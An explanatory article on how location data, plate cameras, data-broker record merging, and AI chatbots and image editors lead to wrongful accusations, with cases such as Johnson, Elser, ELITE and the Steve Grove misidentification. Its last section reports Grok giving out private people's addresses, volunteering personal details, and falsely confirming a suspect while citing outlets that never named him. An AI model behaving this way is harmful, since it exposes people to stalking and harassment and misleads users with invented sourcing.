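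In the warrant application, Staab treated the dot as a sign that the phone was inside the house and said that it had stayed there from 11:24 am to 3:55 pm. Johnson's lawyers write that the officers conceded on appeal that a jury could find both statements false. The lawyers also write that the application left out earlier readings from all over Denver, which would have shown the judge that the phone had been moving around the city.

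The police sent a SWAT team in an armoured vehicle because of the stolen guns. Johnson was watching television in her robe when officers ordered her out through a loudspeaker and pointed guns at her. They put her in a police car, searched and damaged the house, and found none of the stolen property. She later sold the house, her home of 40 years.

A jury awarded her $3.76 million in March 2024, but an appeals court overturned the verdict in May 2025. Colorado Lawyer's *Johnson v. Staab* (2025) explains that the trial judge had let jurors count honest mistakes in the warrant application, when only intentional or reckless ones make a search unconstitutional. The appeals court did not find that the police had read the circle correctly. The state supreme court declined to hear the case in January 2026, and a lower court set a new trial for 30 November.

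### What a correct location leaves open

Even if the iPhone had been in Johnson's living room, the police would have had to infer that the truck and the guns were there too. The thief might have thrown the phone away, and a passer-by might have picked it up.

A location record can mislead because the recorded position is wrong (a measurement error) or because somebody draws the wrong conclusion from a correct position about who was there or what that person did (an inference error). Better receivers and smaller uncertainty circles reduce only measurement errors. They may even make inference errors more likely, since a precise location looks like stronger evidence of guilt.

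A cyclist who passes a house on his usual route may appear in the location data for a burglary there, although he never stopped. A man who gives his old phone to a relative without signing out may seem to have been wherever the relative went. In both cases the software located the device correctly. An investigator can test the inference by checking whether the cyclist takes the same route on other days, or whether the man was using another phone somewhere else at the time.

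### Internet addresses and default coordinates

An internet (IP) address identifies a connection to a network and contains no street or town. Internet providers hold blocks of these addresses and assign them to customers, often for a limited time. Database companies use registration records, locations that users have shared and the time that signals take to travel to guess where each block is in use.

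The timing method can only set an upper limit on how far away a computer is. Signals in glass fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a computer that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away (200 × 10 / 2, because the signal travels there and back). It may be much nearer, since network equipment and indirect cables add delay.

These databases usually identify the right country, are less often right about the city, and can seldom pinpoint a home. A mobile operator may connect customers from a whole region to the internet through one site, so they all appear to be at that site. Someone using a virtual private network, which relays traffic through another computer, appears to be wherever that computer is.

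The most misleading entries are those about which the database has almost no information. A program may still require a latitude and longitude, so the company that runs the database fills in a default, such as a point near the middle of the country. The middle of the contiguous United States is in rural Kansas. If a company used a point there for every internet address that it could place only in the United States, a huge number of unrelated computers would seem to be in the same spot. A family living beside it might get visits about frauds, threats and stolen laptops anywhere in the country.

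Such a coordinate looks like a measurement but isn't one. An accurate error radius around it would be more than 2,000 km. A database can cause the same problem on a smaller scale if it places every unknown address in a town at one central point, where somebody may live or work.

Investigators can ask the internet provider which customer had an IP address at a given time, which is much more reliable than looking up the address on a map. The time has to be exact. If a log records 23:30 in universal time and an officer reads it as New York time in winter, the request will give a time five hours too late, and the provider may name whoever had the address by then. Providers also let many customers share one address, and may then need further technical details to tell them apart. Even a correct answer identifies only the person who pays for the connection. Someone else in the household, a guest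 or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password may have used it.

### Misread plates and old alerts

Automatic number-plate readers photograph passing vehicles, convert the plates to text and compare them with a list of wanted plates. They also let police search past journeys. Boulder County District Court's *Order Denying Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026) describes the system that the company Flock supplies to Boulder, Colorado. The description is based on allegations by residents suing the police, which the court accepts as true for now. Cameras at 31 intersections record every vehicle with the date, time and coordinates. Flock keeps the images for 30 days, and officers can search them without a warrant and map everywhere a vehicle appeared.

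The location is usually the most reliable part of a number-plate record, because the camera is fixed to a pole. Reading the plate is harder, because dirt, glare or a tow bar can make an 8 look like a B. Two American states may also issue the same characters.

Even a small error rate matters when cameras read many plates. Suppose a plate reader gets each character right 99.5 per cent of the time. It then gets a whole seven-character plate right 96.5 per cent of the time (0.995⁷) and misreads about 3,450 plates in every 100,000. If the alert list contains one in every 2,000 possible plates, about 1.7 of these misreadings will match it by accident. If one passing car in 20,000 is wanted, there are five wanted cars among the 100,000, and the reader correctly flags about 4.8 of them. About a quarter of its alerts are then false.

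An officer can catch most of these errors by looking at the photograph before stopping the car. The photograph may clearly show a different plate from the one on the list, or a hatchback when the wanted vehicle is a pick-up truck.

Looking at the photograph does not show whether the alert list is out of date. Suppose police return a woman's stolen car, but nobody removes its plate from the list. A camera later reads the plate correctly, and officers stop her at gunpoint. A force that downloads the list once a day can make the same mistake before its next download, even if somebody corrects the original entry promptly. Officers need to check the current record with the agency that made the entry, before the stop if possible.

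### Chrisanna Elser's drive through Bow Mar

On 22 September 2025, somebody stole a package worth $25 or less from a doorstep in Bow Mar, a small town near Denver. Flock number-plate cameras correctly recorded Chrisanna Elser's green electric truck in the town between 11:52 am and 12:09 pm that day. Five days later, Sergeant Jamie Milliman went to her home in Denver and accused her of the theft. Her doorbell camera recorded him saying, "One hundred percent. No doubt" (The Colorado Sun, 2025).

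Elser had gone to a noon appointment with her tailor, more than a quarter of a mile from the theft. The camera record proved that her truck was in Bow Mar, but not that she had stopped at the victim's house. If 150 vehicles passed the cameras in those 17 minutes, the record alone would give no more reason to suspect her than any of the other 149 drivers. The thief might also have lived in the town or arrived on foot. Milliman also told Elser that she had driven there about 20 times in the previous month. Someone who visits that often is more likely to be in town by coincidence when a crime happens.

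Milliman also had the victim's doorbell video of the thief and was sure it showed Elser. He may have seen a likeness partly because the camera record had already led him to her, as can happen with a photo lineup after a face search. He refused to show her the video, so she could not point out differences. When she later watched it online, she saw the thief run away without getting into a truck.

404 Media's *Cop Used Flock to Wrongfully Accuse a Woman* reports that the officer turned down the woman's offer of footage from her truck's cameras and told her to bring it to court. Body-camera footage that 404 Media obtained shows him yelling at her on the phone when she said she had evidence that cleared her.

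Elser spent days gathering that evidence herself, including her phone's location history, her truck's GPS records and dashboard videos, and pictures from the tailor's security cameras. The dashboard videos showed her driving through Bow Mar twice without stopping. On 15 October the police chief, Bret Cottrell, wrote that he had voided the summons, adding "nicely done btw". A driver with an older car and no location history on her phone would have had much less evidence to send him.

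Plate records can also help clear people, as the search for Robert Dillon's vehicles might have done if the judge had seen it. Police credit the cameras with successes as well. CBS News' *Flock cameras lead Colorado police to wrong suspect* mentions a stolen-vehicle ring, a towing scam and a drive-by shooting in the Denver area. In a stolen-vehicle case, police are looking for the car itself, so a correctly read plate proves much more than it did in the case of the package on a doorstep.

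Cottrell told The Colorado Sun that his officers can't see who is inside a car, but that after a crime they check the cameras to see "who was in the town". The cameras record only which vehicles were there. The Colorado Sun reported that in November 2025 Cottrell reprimanded Milliman and ordered him to take online training in de-escalation, community relations and interviewing.

Elser filed a federal lawsuit on 5 October 2026 against Flock, Milliman, Cottrell and the two towns that Milliman's department serves. She wants damages and limits on how police access vehicle locations, as Luckey (2026) reports in *Flock Safety Sued After Police Track Colorado Woman and Wrongly Accuse Her*. Her proposed class action also covers other Coloradans whose plates Flock has logged, according to Torpey (2026) in *Colorado Woman Sues Flock After Cameras Used in False Package-Theft Accusation*.

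## Wrong addresses and merged identities in data-broker records

A number plate can lead to a car's registered owner, and a face search can lead to a name, but neither shows where that person lives now. The street address usually comes from a file, often a data broker's. The address may be wrong because the person has moved, or because it belongs to someone else with the same name.

### How an address reaches a people-search page

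In this invented example, Maria Garcia, born in 1984, rents a flat at 12 Oak Street in an American county with a million adults. She opens a credit card, and the bank reports the account to a credit bureau. The part of her file that identifies her, called the credit header, contains her name, birth date and addresses but not her debts. She also registers to vote, contests a parking ticket in court and joins a supermarket loyalty scheme. Her address is now in a credit header, a voter roll, a court file and a marketing list.

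*Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) describes how people-search brokers digitise public records, link them to particular people and sell them online, often for a few dollars or less. Getting a paper record usually meant knowing roughly where the person lived and visiting a government building, whereas a people-search page requires only a name and perhaps an approximate age to tell one "Jane Doe" from another. *Open a credit card, and ICE learns where you live* (Toohey, 2026) reports that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants, can get credit headers without a warrant through a $125 million deal with the information company Thomson Reuters.

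In March, Garcia moves from Oak Street to Pine Avenue, across the county. She tells her bank right away, but the voter roll lists Oak Street until she registers again, and the court has no reason to update a closed case. The supermarket may keep selling her old address for years. If a broker buys the supermarket's list in September and dates the entry by when it received the list, Oak Street will look like her newer address.

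*Address Behavior Intelligence*, a sales page from the credit bureau TransUnion, reports that nearly 12 per cent of Americans moved in the past year. If everyone were equally likely to move, an address list that nobody updated would be right for 88 per cent of people after one year, 68 per cent after three (0.88³) and 53 per cent after five. Because some people move every year and others hardly ever, a real list would be somewhat more accurate overall, but much less accurate for people who move often.

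TransUnion sells a "most likely current address", which it works out partly from internet connections and devices at each property. These signals can show that somebody lives in a flat, but not, on their own, that the person is Garcia, because the family who moved in after her also have phones and a router.

### How two people become one record

Garcia's profile can also include another woman's address. Brokers receive records with misspelt names and missing birth dates, and many of the records share no identifying number, so brokers have to infer which ones describe the same person. They seldom publish their matching rules, but a standard method of record linkage, set out by the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter in 1969, shows how mistakes arise.

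The software compares two records field by field. Each field has two probabilities: m is the chance that it agrees if both records belong to the same person, and u is the chance that it agrees if they belong to different people. If the field agrees, its weight is:

w = log₂(m / u)

If it disagrees, the weight is:

w = log₂((1 − m) / (1 − u))

The software adds the weights and links the records if the total is above a threshold. It keeps them apart if the total is below a second, lower threshold, and leaves pairs in between for a reviewer to check. Each extra point doubles the odds that the records belong to the same person, as long as agreement in one field doesn't make agreement in another more likely.

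Suppose the broker receives a debt record for a different Maria Garcia, also born in 1984, who lives at 90 Elm Road. It compares this record with the tenant's profile, using average figures for how often strangers share a name:

| Field | Result | Chance if same person | Chance if different people | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | agrees | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | +6.6 |
| Surname | agrees | 0.95 | 0.001 | 950 | +9.9 |
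| Birth year | agrees | 0.98 | 0.014 | 70 | +6.1 |
| Street address | differs | 0.40 | about 1 | 0.4 | −1.3 |
| Total | | | | 2.5 million | +21.3 |

If the broker links every record that scores above 20, it adds the other woman's debt and address to the tenant's profile. The different street barely lowers the score, because people move so often that two addresses are weak evidence of two people.

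The averages understate how common this name is. Suppose 3 per cent of adults in the county have the surname Garcia and 2 per cent have the first name Maria. The surname's weight then falls from 9.9 to 5.0 and the first name's from 6.6 to 5.6. The total is now 15.4, which is too low to link the records.

Before the comparison, the chance that a debt record from this county belongs to the tenant is one in a million. The average figures multiply the odds by about 2.5 million, which makes the link look 72 per cent likely to be right. The county's own figures multiply them by about 42,000, which gives a probability of only 4 per cent. The county's figures give a lower probability because about eight other women there would be called Maria Garcia and have the same birth year (1,000,000 × 0.03 × 0.02 × 0.014). The true number is probably higher, because someone called Garcia is more likely than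 other people to be called Maria.

A full birth date would prevent most of these mistakes, because the chance that any of the eight shares the tenant's birthday is only about 2 per cent. But some records give only a year or an age. Someone on a people-search page who knows only that Garcia is about 40 and allows a range of five birth years has about 42 namesakes to choose from.

A broker that uses average name weights for everyone will also merge more people from communities where a few surnames are very common. One bad link can cause others, because once the tenant's profile contains both Oak Street and Elm Road, new records for either woman will match it on address as well as name.

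A higher threshold for matching records would prevent some mergers but split more people's records into separate profiles, one of which may keep an old address indefinitely. A debt collector may prefer a lower threshold, since sending one wasted letter to an extra address is better than risking never finding the debtor.

### False entries in background checks

The best measurement of such errors comes from criminal records. Lageson and Stewart (2023), in *The problem with criminal records*, compared official state reports on 101 people with two private background checks on each, and interviewed the participants. One check came from a regulated company of the kind employers and landlords use, and the other from unregulated sources such as people-search websites, according to the University of Maryland's *Study Shows Background Checks Don’t Always Check Out*.

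The regulated check contained at least one false entry, such as a charge the person never had, for 60 per cent of participants, and the unregulated check did for 50 per cent. About 90 per cent of participants had at least one real charge missing. In a statement quoted by the trade news site HR Dive, Stewart attributed the errors partly to matching on names and birth dates instead of unique identifiers such as fingerprints.

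These percentages count people with at least one error, so they don't mean that half of all entries were false. The participants were all in New Jersey, and unlike most Americans, at least about 90 per cent of them must have had a criminal record, because a check can only omit a charge that exists. A real charge from another state might also have seemed false because it wasn't in New Jersey's report, though the interviews could have caught some of those. With 101 people, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is too wide to show that the regulated check was worse. Still, the study provides no evidence that regulation had made the records more accurate.

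The study also did not test home addresses. A profile's address can be right or wrong whether or not the profile contains a stranger's criminal charge.

### Letters and visits meant for someone else

Somebody can lose a job or a flat because of a false charge. According to the US Justice Department's summary, *The Problem with Criminal Records* includes examples of errors limiting people's opportunities. The employer or landlord may choose another applicant with a clean report without mentioning the charge.

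A merged profile can also send people to the wrong home. In the invented example, a debt collector who buys the tenant's profile may pursue her for the other woman's debt. Police with a warrant for the woman on Elm Road may go to Pine Avenue, where the tenant shares her name and birth year but has done nothing. If the collector sues, the court papers may go to the tenant's address, and the woman who owes the money may lose the case without knowing about it.

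An out-of-date address can expose whoever lives there now to harm meant for someone else. Sherman writes that abusive people have used data brokers for decades to find, stalk and even murder their victims. If an abuser were looking for Garcia, the old record could lead him to the family now living in the Oak Street flat.

### ELITE's address confidence score

ICE officers have an app called ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), made by the data-analysis company Palantir, that scores the reliability of addresses. Cox (2026) reported in 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* that the app shows potential deportation targets on a map. When an officer selects one, it displays the person's name, photograph, birth date and address, along with the source of the address and an "address confidence score". A leaked user guide includes example scores of 98.95 and 77.25 out of 100.

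According to the guide, the score depends on where the address came from and how recent the data is. Sources can include the US health department, the immigration benefits agency and CLEAR. Feng and Stanley (2026), in *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump’s Abusive Removal Campaign*, conclude that CLEAR is most likely the Thomson Reuters product of that name, which gives police access to data-broker records.

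Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026) point out in *From Records to Raids* that the public record lacks information about ELITE's precise data sources, accuracy and safeguards for human review. ICE could check the calibration of ELITE's address scores by counting how often officers found the person at addresses with scores near 77.

A score based only on an address's source and date cannot detect a merged identity. A recent address from a trusted agency would score highly even if it belonged to a different Maria Garcia. An old address that a broker had resold with a new date would also score too high.

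The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, describes a much more limited tool. According to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, the AI in ELITE consists of language models that extract addresses from warrants and criminal history records, which are hard to search. A model could introduce errors at this step, for example by copying the address of an arrest instead of the suspect's home address. DHS states that officers validate the results and that the addresses are not a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people.

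For that reason, DHS has decided that ELITE is not "high-impact", a label that would bring stricter safeguards. Varoon Mathur, a former White House adviser on AI, told FedScoop that the classification was "jarring to see". Feng and Stanley think the inventory understates what ELITE can do.

Testimony from an ICE officer suggests that the score affects where officers go. 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE* reports that the officer, identified only as JB, compared the app to Google Maps. JB said officers head for places with many pins on the map and would skip a house where the chance of finding the person was "like 10 percent". Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* likewise describes the score as the likelihood that the person is at the address, but nothing public shows that the score is a probability.

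Even if a score of 50 meant a 50% chance that the person sought lived at that address, a block of flats with 20 pins, each scored 50, would contain only about ten of the people sought. Officers might also encounter anyone else in the building, including whoever now lives at the ten or so outdated or wrong addresses.

In February 2026, federal judge Mustafa Kasubhai in Oregon highlighted testimony that ELITE's leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate", according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. Witnesses also testified that the map shows people with an "immigration nexus", which can mean any past contact with immigration authorities. Even a correct address can therefore lead officers to a naturalised citizen they have no reason to arrest.

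Palantir gave a different account to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which reports that the company describes ELITE as a tool for finding the likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final removal orders, and its own role as "data integration". EFF replies that officers have testified to using the app to choose places for sweeps, and that a leaked guide includes instructions for turning off the app's filters and displaying every target in a dataset.

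The only public figure for how well the technology works comes from Matthew Elliston, an ICE official. He said at a trade show that Palantir's systems had raised the agency's success rate in locating targets from about 27 per cent to nearly 80, Latin Times reports. At that rate, officers would still fail to find the person about one time in five. The rate could rise without any address becoming more accurate if officers stopped visiting low-scoring homes, as JB described.

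404 Media's *ICE Agents Have List of 20 Million People on Their iPhones* reported from the same event that officers effectively have 20 million people's details on their phones. Even a 1 per cent error rate would mean 200,000 people with wrong addresses. Cox reports that, besides using the databases, ICE pays private investigators and bounty hunters to help verify addresses.

None of this reporting identifies a home that officers wrongly raided because of an ELITE score. The Oregon case includes a different mistaken inference. Officers in Woodburn saw a man get into a van, ran its number plate and concluded that the registered owner was on a target list. They then followed the van without confirming who was driving. Biometric Update traces that decision to the plate search, not to an address in ELITE.

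The app may soon draw on voter data. ICE has combined this data with other information and plans to add it to the app, according to *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery* (Kimery, 2026). A voter roll may help confirm a current address, but it may also contain the old address of someone who moved and never re-registered.

### Why a wrong record is hard to correct

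Suppose the tenant finds the other woman's debt on a people-search page and persuades the site to delete it. The entry may come back with the broker's next delivery of data. The site can keep a list of deleted records to prevent this, but it then has to recognise the entry when it returns, which is another record linkage problem. If the new copy reads "M. Garcia-Ruiz", the software may treat it as a different person.

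Other sites that bought the same data still have the false entry, and a chatbot that searches the web may repeat it. Five websites that list Elm Road don't corroborate each other if their entries all come from one broker's mistake, though a user may take them as strong confirmation.

The Appeal reports that background-check firms frequently include expunged records and mix up people with the same name. A court can expunge a record from its own files, but a company that bought the record earlier may keep selling the old version.

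The family on Oak Street have even less chance of correcting the error. Their address is on Garcia's profile, and they may not know her name. A broker also has good reason to refuse strangers who ask to change her record, because one of them might be trying to harm her.

Many people-search sites forbid customers from using their data for hiring, renting out homes or lending. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies that supply data for those uses to take steps to ensure its accuracy, so the ban helps a site argue that this requirement doesn't apply to it. A landlord can ignore the ban and search for an applicant, who may never learn which site the landlord used.

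People in a government database may have no page to look up. For some kinds of data matching between US agencies, federal law requires the government to notify people and let them verify the information before acting against them. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues say it is unclear whether ELITE falls under that law, and they found no clear sign that its targets had received notice or a chance to check their records.

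Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, reports that the government never published a legally required privacy assessment for ELITE. Some new officers also had access to the app before they passed background checks. Just Futures Law, an immigrants' rights group, has sued ICE to obtain its Palantir contracts and training materials, which might show what officers learn about the score.

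## Chatbots, AI-altered photographs and false accusations online

A user who types a name and the word "address" into a chatbot with web search may get a one-sentence reply that includes a street, without having to visit a people-search site.

### How a chatbot chooses between namesakes

Suppose a man asks a chatbot where Maria Garcia lives in the invented county where the tenant of that name moved to Pine Avenue. The chatbot's language model writes one or more search queries, and a search engine returns a ranked list of pages. The system copies passages from the top few pages into the model's input, next to the question. The model then generates its answer one word or part of a word at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far.

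The passages may describe different women. Deciding whether they do is record linkage, but the model does it while writing, without explicit weights, a threshold or a reviewer for doubtful cases. With the name frequencies assumed earlier, about 600 women in the county have that name (1,000,000 × 0.03 × 0.02). If the man adds that she is a nurse, and one adult in 60 is a nurse, about ten remain. A random pick would be right about a tenth of the time. In practice the search engine favours the woman with the most written about her, such as a Maria Garcia with a business website or a court case, and she may not be the one he means.

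The answer may also leave out uncertainty stated in its sources. For example, a people-search page may list 12 Oak Street as a "possible address, last seen 2021" for one Maria Garcia, with several other women of the same name listed below her. The chatbot may turn this into "Maria Garcia lives at 12 Oak Street". If the answer links to the page, a user who opens it can still see the label and the other women.

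To search for a person in a picture by name, a system first needs the name, which may come from a caption, text in the picture, web pages with similar pictures or the account that posted it. On 29 November 2025 Dave Portnoy, the founder of the US media company Barstool Sports, posted a picture of the vandalised lawn outside his Florida home. Another user asked xAI's chatbot Grok where the home was. According to Wilkins, in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy’s Home Address*, Grok replied with what appeared to be Portnoy's full home address, and the reply had more than 1.3 million views. Wilkins compared the address with street-level pictures and seemed to find the same yard. Nobody outside xAI knows how Grok got the address, but Portnoy's name was on the post, so Grok may not have needed to recognise the scene.

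### The Futurism test of Grok

Portnoy is famous, and newspapers had covered his purchase of the house. A few days later, the technology news site Futurism tried the free web version of Grok on 33 people who were not public figures, often typing only a name and "address". Dupré, in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, reports the results:

| Result | Searches |
|---|---|
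| Current home address | 10 |
| Correct but out-of-date home address | 7 |
| Correct work address | 4 |
| Addresses and other details of somebody else | 12 |
| Flat refusal | 1 |

These add up to 34, so at least one search counts twice. For example, Grok once offered two lists of people to choose from, and one included the right person's current address.

The old addresses and the strangers' addresses together account for up to 19 searches, nearly twice as many as the current addresses. Somebody who acted on one of those answers could have ended up at the home of a person who had nothing to do with the search. Most of the concern about this test was about a different risk, that a stalker could find a victim. Grok often listed several people with similar names and asked for more information to narrow the search. Unlike a single address, a list shows the user that the answer is uncertain, but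 it also exposes everyone on it. Grok frequently added phone numbers, email addresses and the names and addresses of relatives, although nobody had asked for them.

The sample is too small to give a precise error rate. Ten out of 33 is 30 per cent, but the true rate for similar names could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 47 per cent. Dupré does not explain how Futurism chose the names, and people with rare names are much easier to find than people with common ones, such as Maria Garcia. The test also covers only one product at one time. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests, so the results do not describe chatbots in general.

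xAI did not respond to Futurism's questions. An entry in the AI Incident Database's *Grok Reportedly Disclosed Adult Performer Siri Dahl's Legal Name and Birthdate* suggests that the problem continued into February 2026. Dahl had worked to keep those details private, and Grok reportedly volunteered them when nobody had asked. That is a single report about one person, however, and cannot show whether Grok would do better or worse on the same 33 names now.

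### Why software cannot see behind a mask

People who have no name to search for, only a picture of a blurred or covered face, may also use a chatbot that can edit pictures. They ask it to "enhance" the picture or remove a mask, and it returns a sharp portrait.

Blur destroys information that software cannot restore with certainty. Suppose a camera averages four neighbouring points with brightness 10, 10, 90 and 90 into one pixel of 50. To enlarge the picture, software has to turn that 50 back into four values. It could choose 90, 10, 10 and 90, or 50 four times, and both would fit the photograph perfectly. The software chooses values typical of the pictures it was trained on. *HDRFace*, a 2026 paper on restoring blurred faces, reports that its method could invent details such as the corners of the eyes, the alignment of the teeth or an earring, even when the face as a whole stayed close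 to the original.

A mask leaves even less to work with, because the photograph doesn't show the mouth or jaw. A diffusion model, a common type of image generator, fills the gap with random noise and removes the noise in small steps until the area looks like part of a face and fits the visible part. The model has learned what faces generally look like, so it can generate a believable jaw, but it cannot determine what this man's jaw looks like, and different starting noise produces a different jaw.

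Better models don't solve this by themselves. *When Diffusion Models Forget Who You Are* (Ding, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to fill large gaps in a photograph more faithfully, but the system needs several other photographs of the same person, five in the experiments, and someone who has those usually already knows who the masked man is.

Cooper and Farid (2026) measured how much the invented faces differ from the real ones. They cut the lower half off photographs of 400 people, then asked ChatGPT and Gemini to complete them all and Grok to complete 80 of them. They also gave ChatGPT and Gemini pictures of 91 US senators in real medical masks. Face recognition software then compared each result with a real photograph of the person, on a scale from −1 to 1.

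| Pair of pictures | Average similarity score |
|---|---|
| Two real photographs of one person | 0.71 |
| Two different people of the same sex and race | 0.04 |
| Real face and Gemini's completion | 0.52 |
| Real face and Grok's completion | 0.51 |
| Real face and ChatGPT's completion | 0.34 |
| Senator's portrait and ChatGPT's unmasking | 0.41 |
| Senator's portrait and Gemini's unmasking | 0.37 |

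The completed faces are much closer to the right person's face than a random stranger's is. At a threshold that allows one false match per million comparisons, 48 per cent of the unmasked senators matched their portraits. Somebody could take that as evidence that unmasking partly works.

But the eyes and forehead in those pictures are real, and they contribute to the score. The study does not report how well the masked photographs would have matched without any filling in, so the invented mouths and jaws may have added nothing. The senators' faces may also have been in the models' training data, which is much less likely for an ordinary suspect's face. The scores also varied between attempts, ranging from 0.29 to 0.54 when Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT unmask the same senator 100 times.

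Searching a large gallery with such a picture would mostly return strangers. In the earlier example, where a gallery of 10 million faces includes the person sought half the time, the one-in-a-million threshold gave about 10 false matches per search. A search with an unmasked picture would find the right person about 24 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.48), so only about 2 per cent of the matches would be right. This assumes that invented faces match strangers no more often than real faces do, which Cooper and Farid did not test.

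### The two Steve Groves

On 7 January 2026 an ICE officer in Minneapolis shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old woman, in her car. Bystanders filmed the officer, who kept his mask on. Within hours people were asking Grok to edit the mask out of images of him.

According to Duke (2026), in *Photos Of Unmasked ICE Agent Involved In Renee Nicole Good Shooting*, one X user admitted in the caption to asking Grok to remove the mask. Another posted a version of the picture as a real photograph of the killer and asked whether anyone had seen him. Other versions showed him smiling or with both hands on his phone. People who saw several versions could have noticed the inconsistencies, but each looked like a frame from a real video because the street, the uniform and the pointing hand were real.

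That evening the picture began to circulate with the name Steve Grove. Thompson's *Steve Grove Is NOT The Name Of The ICE Agent* (2026) describes a Facebook post that urged readers to contact the county prosecutor and demand Grove's prosecution. By the next morning strangers were attacking at least two men: Steve Grove, publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, and Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri. The shop owner told a local newspaper that he never went by "Steve", did not work for ICE and had 20 inches of hair, according to MPR News' *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026).

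The publisher found a post that read "Let's find his address and whole history", and thousands more posts followed. *False Identification of ICE Shooter as “Steve Grove” Targets Unrelated Individuals* (Hillis, 2026) reports that the shop owner and his family received threats. Meta removed the shop owner's personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal.

It is still unclear where the name came from. Cooper and Farid write that the invented picture led to the misidentification. Renée DiResta, a disinformation researcher, suggested to the publisher that somebody may have run the picture through a reverse image search, which returned the name. The Missouri shop owner's resemblance to the man in the pictures, noted by Tuquero (2026) in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, supports this explanation. If DiResta is right, the search found someone who looked like the probe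 image, as face searches do, but Grok had made up half of that image. The publisher then became a target only because he had the same name and lived in the right state. Alternatively, somebody may have guessed the name, and people saw the resemblance afterwards.

The *Star Tribune* identified the officer as Jonathan Ross on 8 January. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, had said that a car dragged the same officer in June, and court records of that incident named Ross. This evidence did not depend on the video or on any picture made from it.

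Attacks on the publisher continued after the correction. An X account with more than 155,000 followers claimed that Grove and his newspaper shared responsibility for the shooting, and others called for a boycott. When the original accusation that Grove fired the gun could no longer be defended, some people accused the paper of a cover-up instead.

Users have repeated the experiment since. In February 2026 the FBI released doorbell footage of a man in a ski mask at the home of Nancy Guthrie, a missing 84-year-old in Arizona. The newsletter article *Computer, Enhance* describes how one user had Grok remove the mask and called the result "better than nothing". Another had Grok add a keffiyeh, an Arab headscarf. The altered picture can therefore also reflect what the user already believes about the culprit.

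### Suspects that chatbots named

In the Grove case, people attached a name to a face that AI had supplied. After a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a Utah university on 10 September 2025, chatbots also supplied or confirmed names.

Michael Mallinson, a 77-year-old retired banker, was at home in Toronto when Charlie Kirk was shot. Futurism, citing the *New York Times*, reports that a fake X account posing as a Fox television station in Reno named him as the killer and posted his photograph. When other users asked Grok whether this was true, it said that it was and cited "verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News". It also described him as a registered Democrat from Utah and said that a photograph appeared to show him at the scene. NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025) found that none of the three outlets had named him.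 The fake station may explain why Grok cited Fox, but not why it cited the other two.

CBS News found 10 posts in which Grok misidentified the suspect before the authorities named Tyler Robinson, a 22-year-old from Utah. Grok eventually acknowledged the error, but by then other users were spreading the wrong name and face.

On the evening after the shooting, Google's AI Overview, a summary above the search results, identified Hunter Kozak as the person the FBI was looking for. Kozak was the last person to ask Kirk a question before the shot. Many pages about the killing would have mentioned both him and the unnamed suspect, and the summary may have confused the two. Google told CBS News that its systems might have misread web content or missed some context, and that the vast majority of searches on the subject gave accurate answers. Even if both statements are true, a low error rate does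 not help Kozak. The false summary had disappeared by the next morning.

AI-altered pictures also caused problems in this case. X users asked Grok to sharpen the FBI's security-camera stills, and it produced a picture of a different man. It also turned the flag and eagle on the suspect's shirt into random shapes, according to PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter*. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Utah, shared one of these pictures, with Grok's watermark, as a "much clearer image of the suspect". It later added that the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced.

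When police released Robinson's mugshot, people on TikTok compared it with the altered picture, saw a different chin and nose, and argued that police had the wrong man. An altered picture can therefore lead people to doubt a correct identification as well as to make a false one.

Asking a chatbot is not a reliable way to check whether a picture is genuine. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Grok repeatedly said an altered photograph of a White House dinner was genuine. ChatGPT and Gemini said it was not, and Microsoft's Copilot said it had too little evidence to decide.

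### From a guess to a threat

False accusations spread easily when the authorities have not named a suspect. Abels, Briceño and Tuquero (2025) describe how social media users and television commentators made their own claims about who was responsible on the day after Kirk's death. Someone posts a guess, a joke or a deliberate lie, and others repeat it. Each copy looks like a separate report to readers who can't see where it came from.

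Counting copied posts as independent reports can mislead, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a first guess has a 1 per cent chance of being right, and each independent report naming the same man doubles the odds. Ten independent reports would multiply the odds by 1,024 (2¹⁰) and raise the chance to about 91 per cent. If all ten posts copy a single report, they count as only one, and the chance rises to only about 2 per cent.

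A chatbot that searches recent posts finds these copies and may treat them as confirmation. Users then share its answer as further proof. S. Shyam Sundar, who studies AI at Penn State University, told CBS News that people are more likely to trust a machine than a stranger online because they don't think of machines as partisan. In Mallinson's case, Grok also named three news organisations as its sources, so the claim seemed to come from professional reporters rather than a fake account.

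The next step is finding an address, and in the Grove case people asked for one within a day. One user posted an AI-made picture of the officer on Threads and urged others to find his address but leave his children alone. The post got thousands of likes, according to *Computer, Enhance*. If a user had then given Grok only the name, it might have returned details of several men called Steve Grove, and any of them could have received a threatening letter. Even a chatbot that gives no address can contribute by telling the user where else to look, as the US privacy group EPIC points out.

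Neither case includes every step. Reports on Mallinson cover the guess, its repetition and the chatbot's endorsement. Reports on the Groves cover the invented face, the calls for an address and the threats, but they do not show that anyone got an address for either man from a chatbot.

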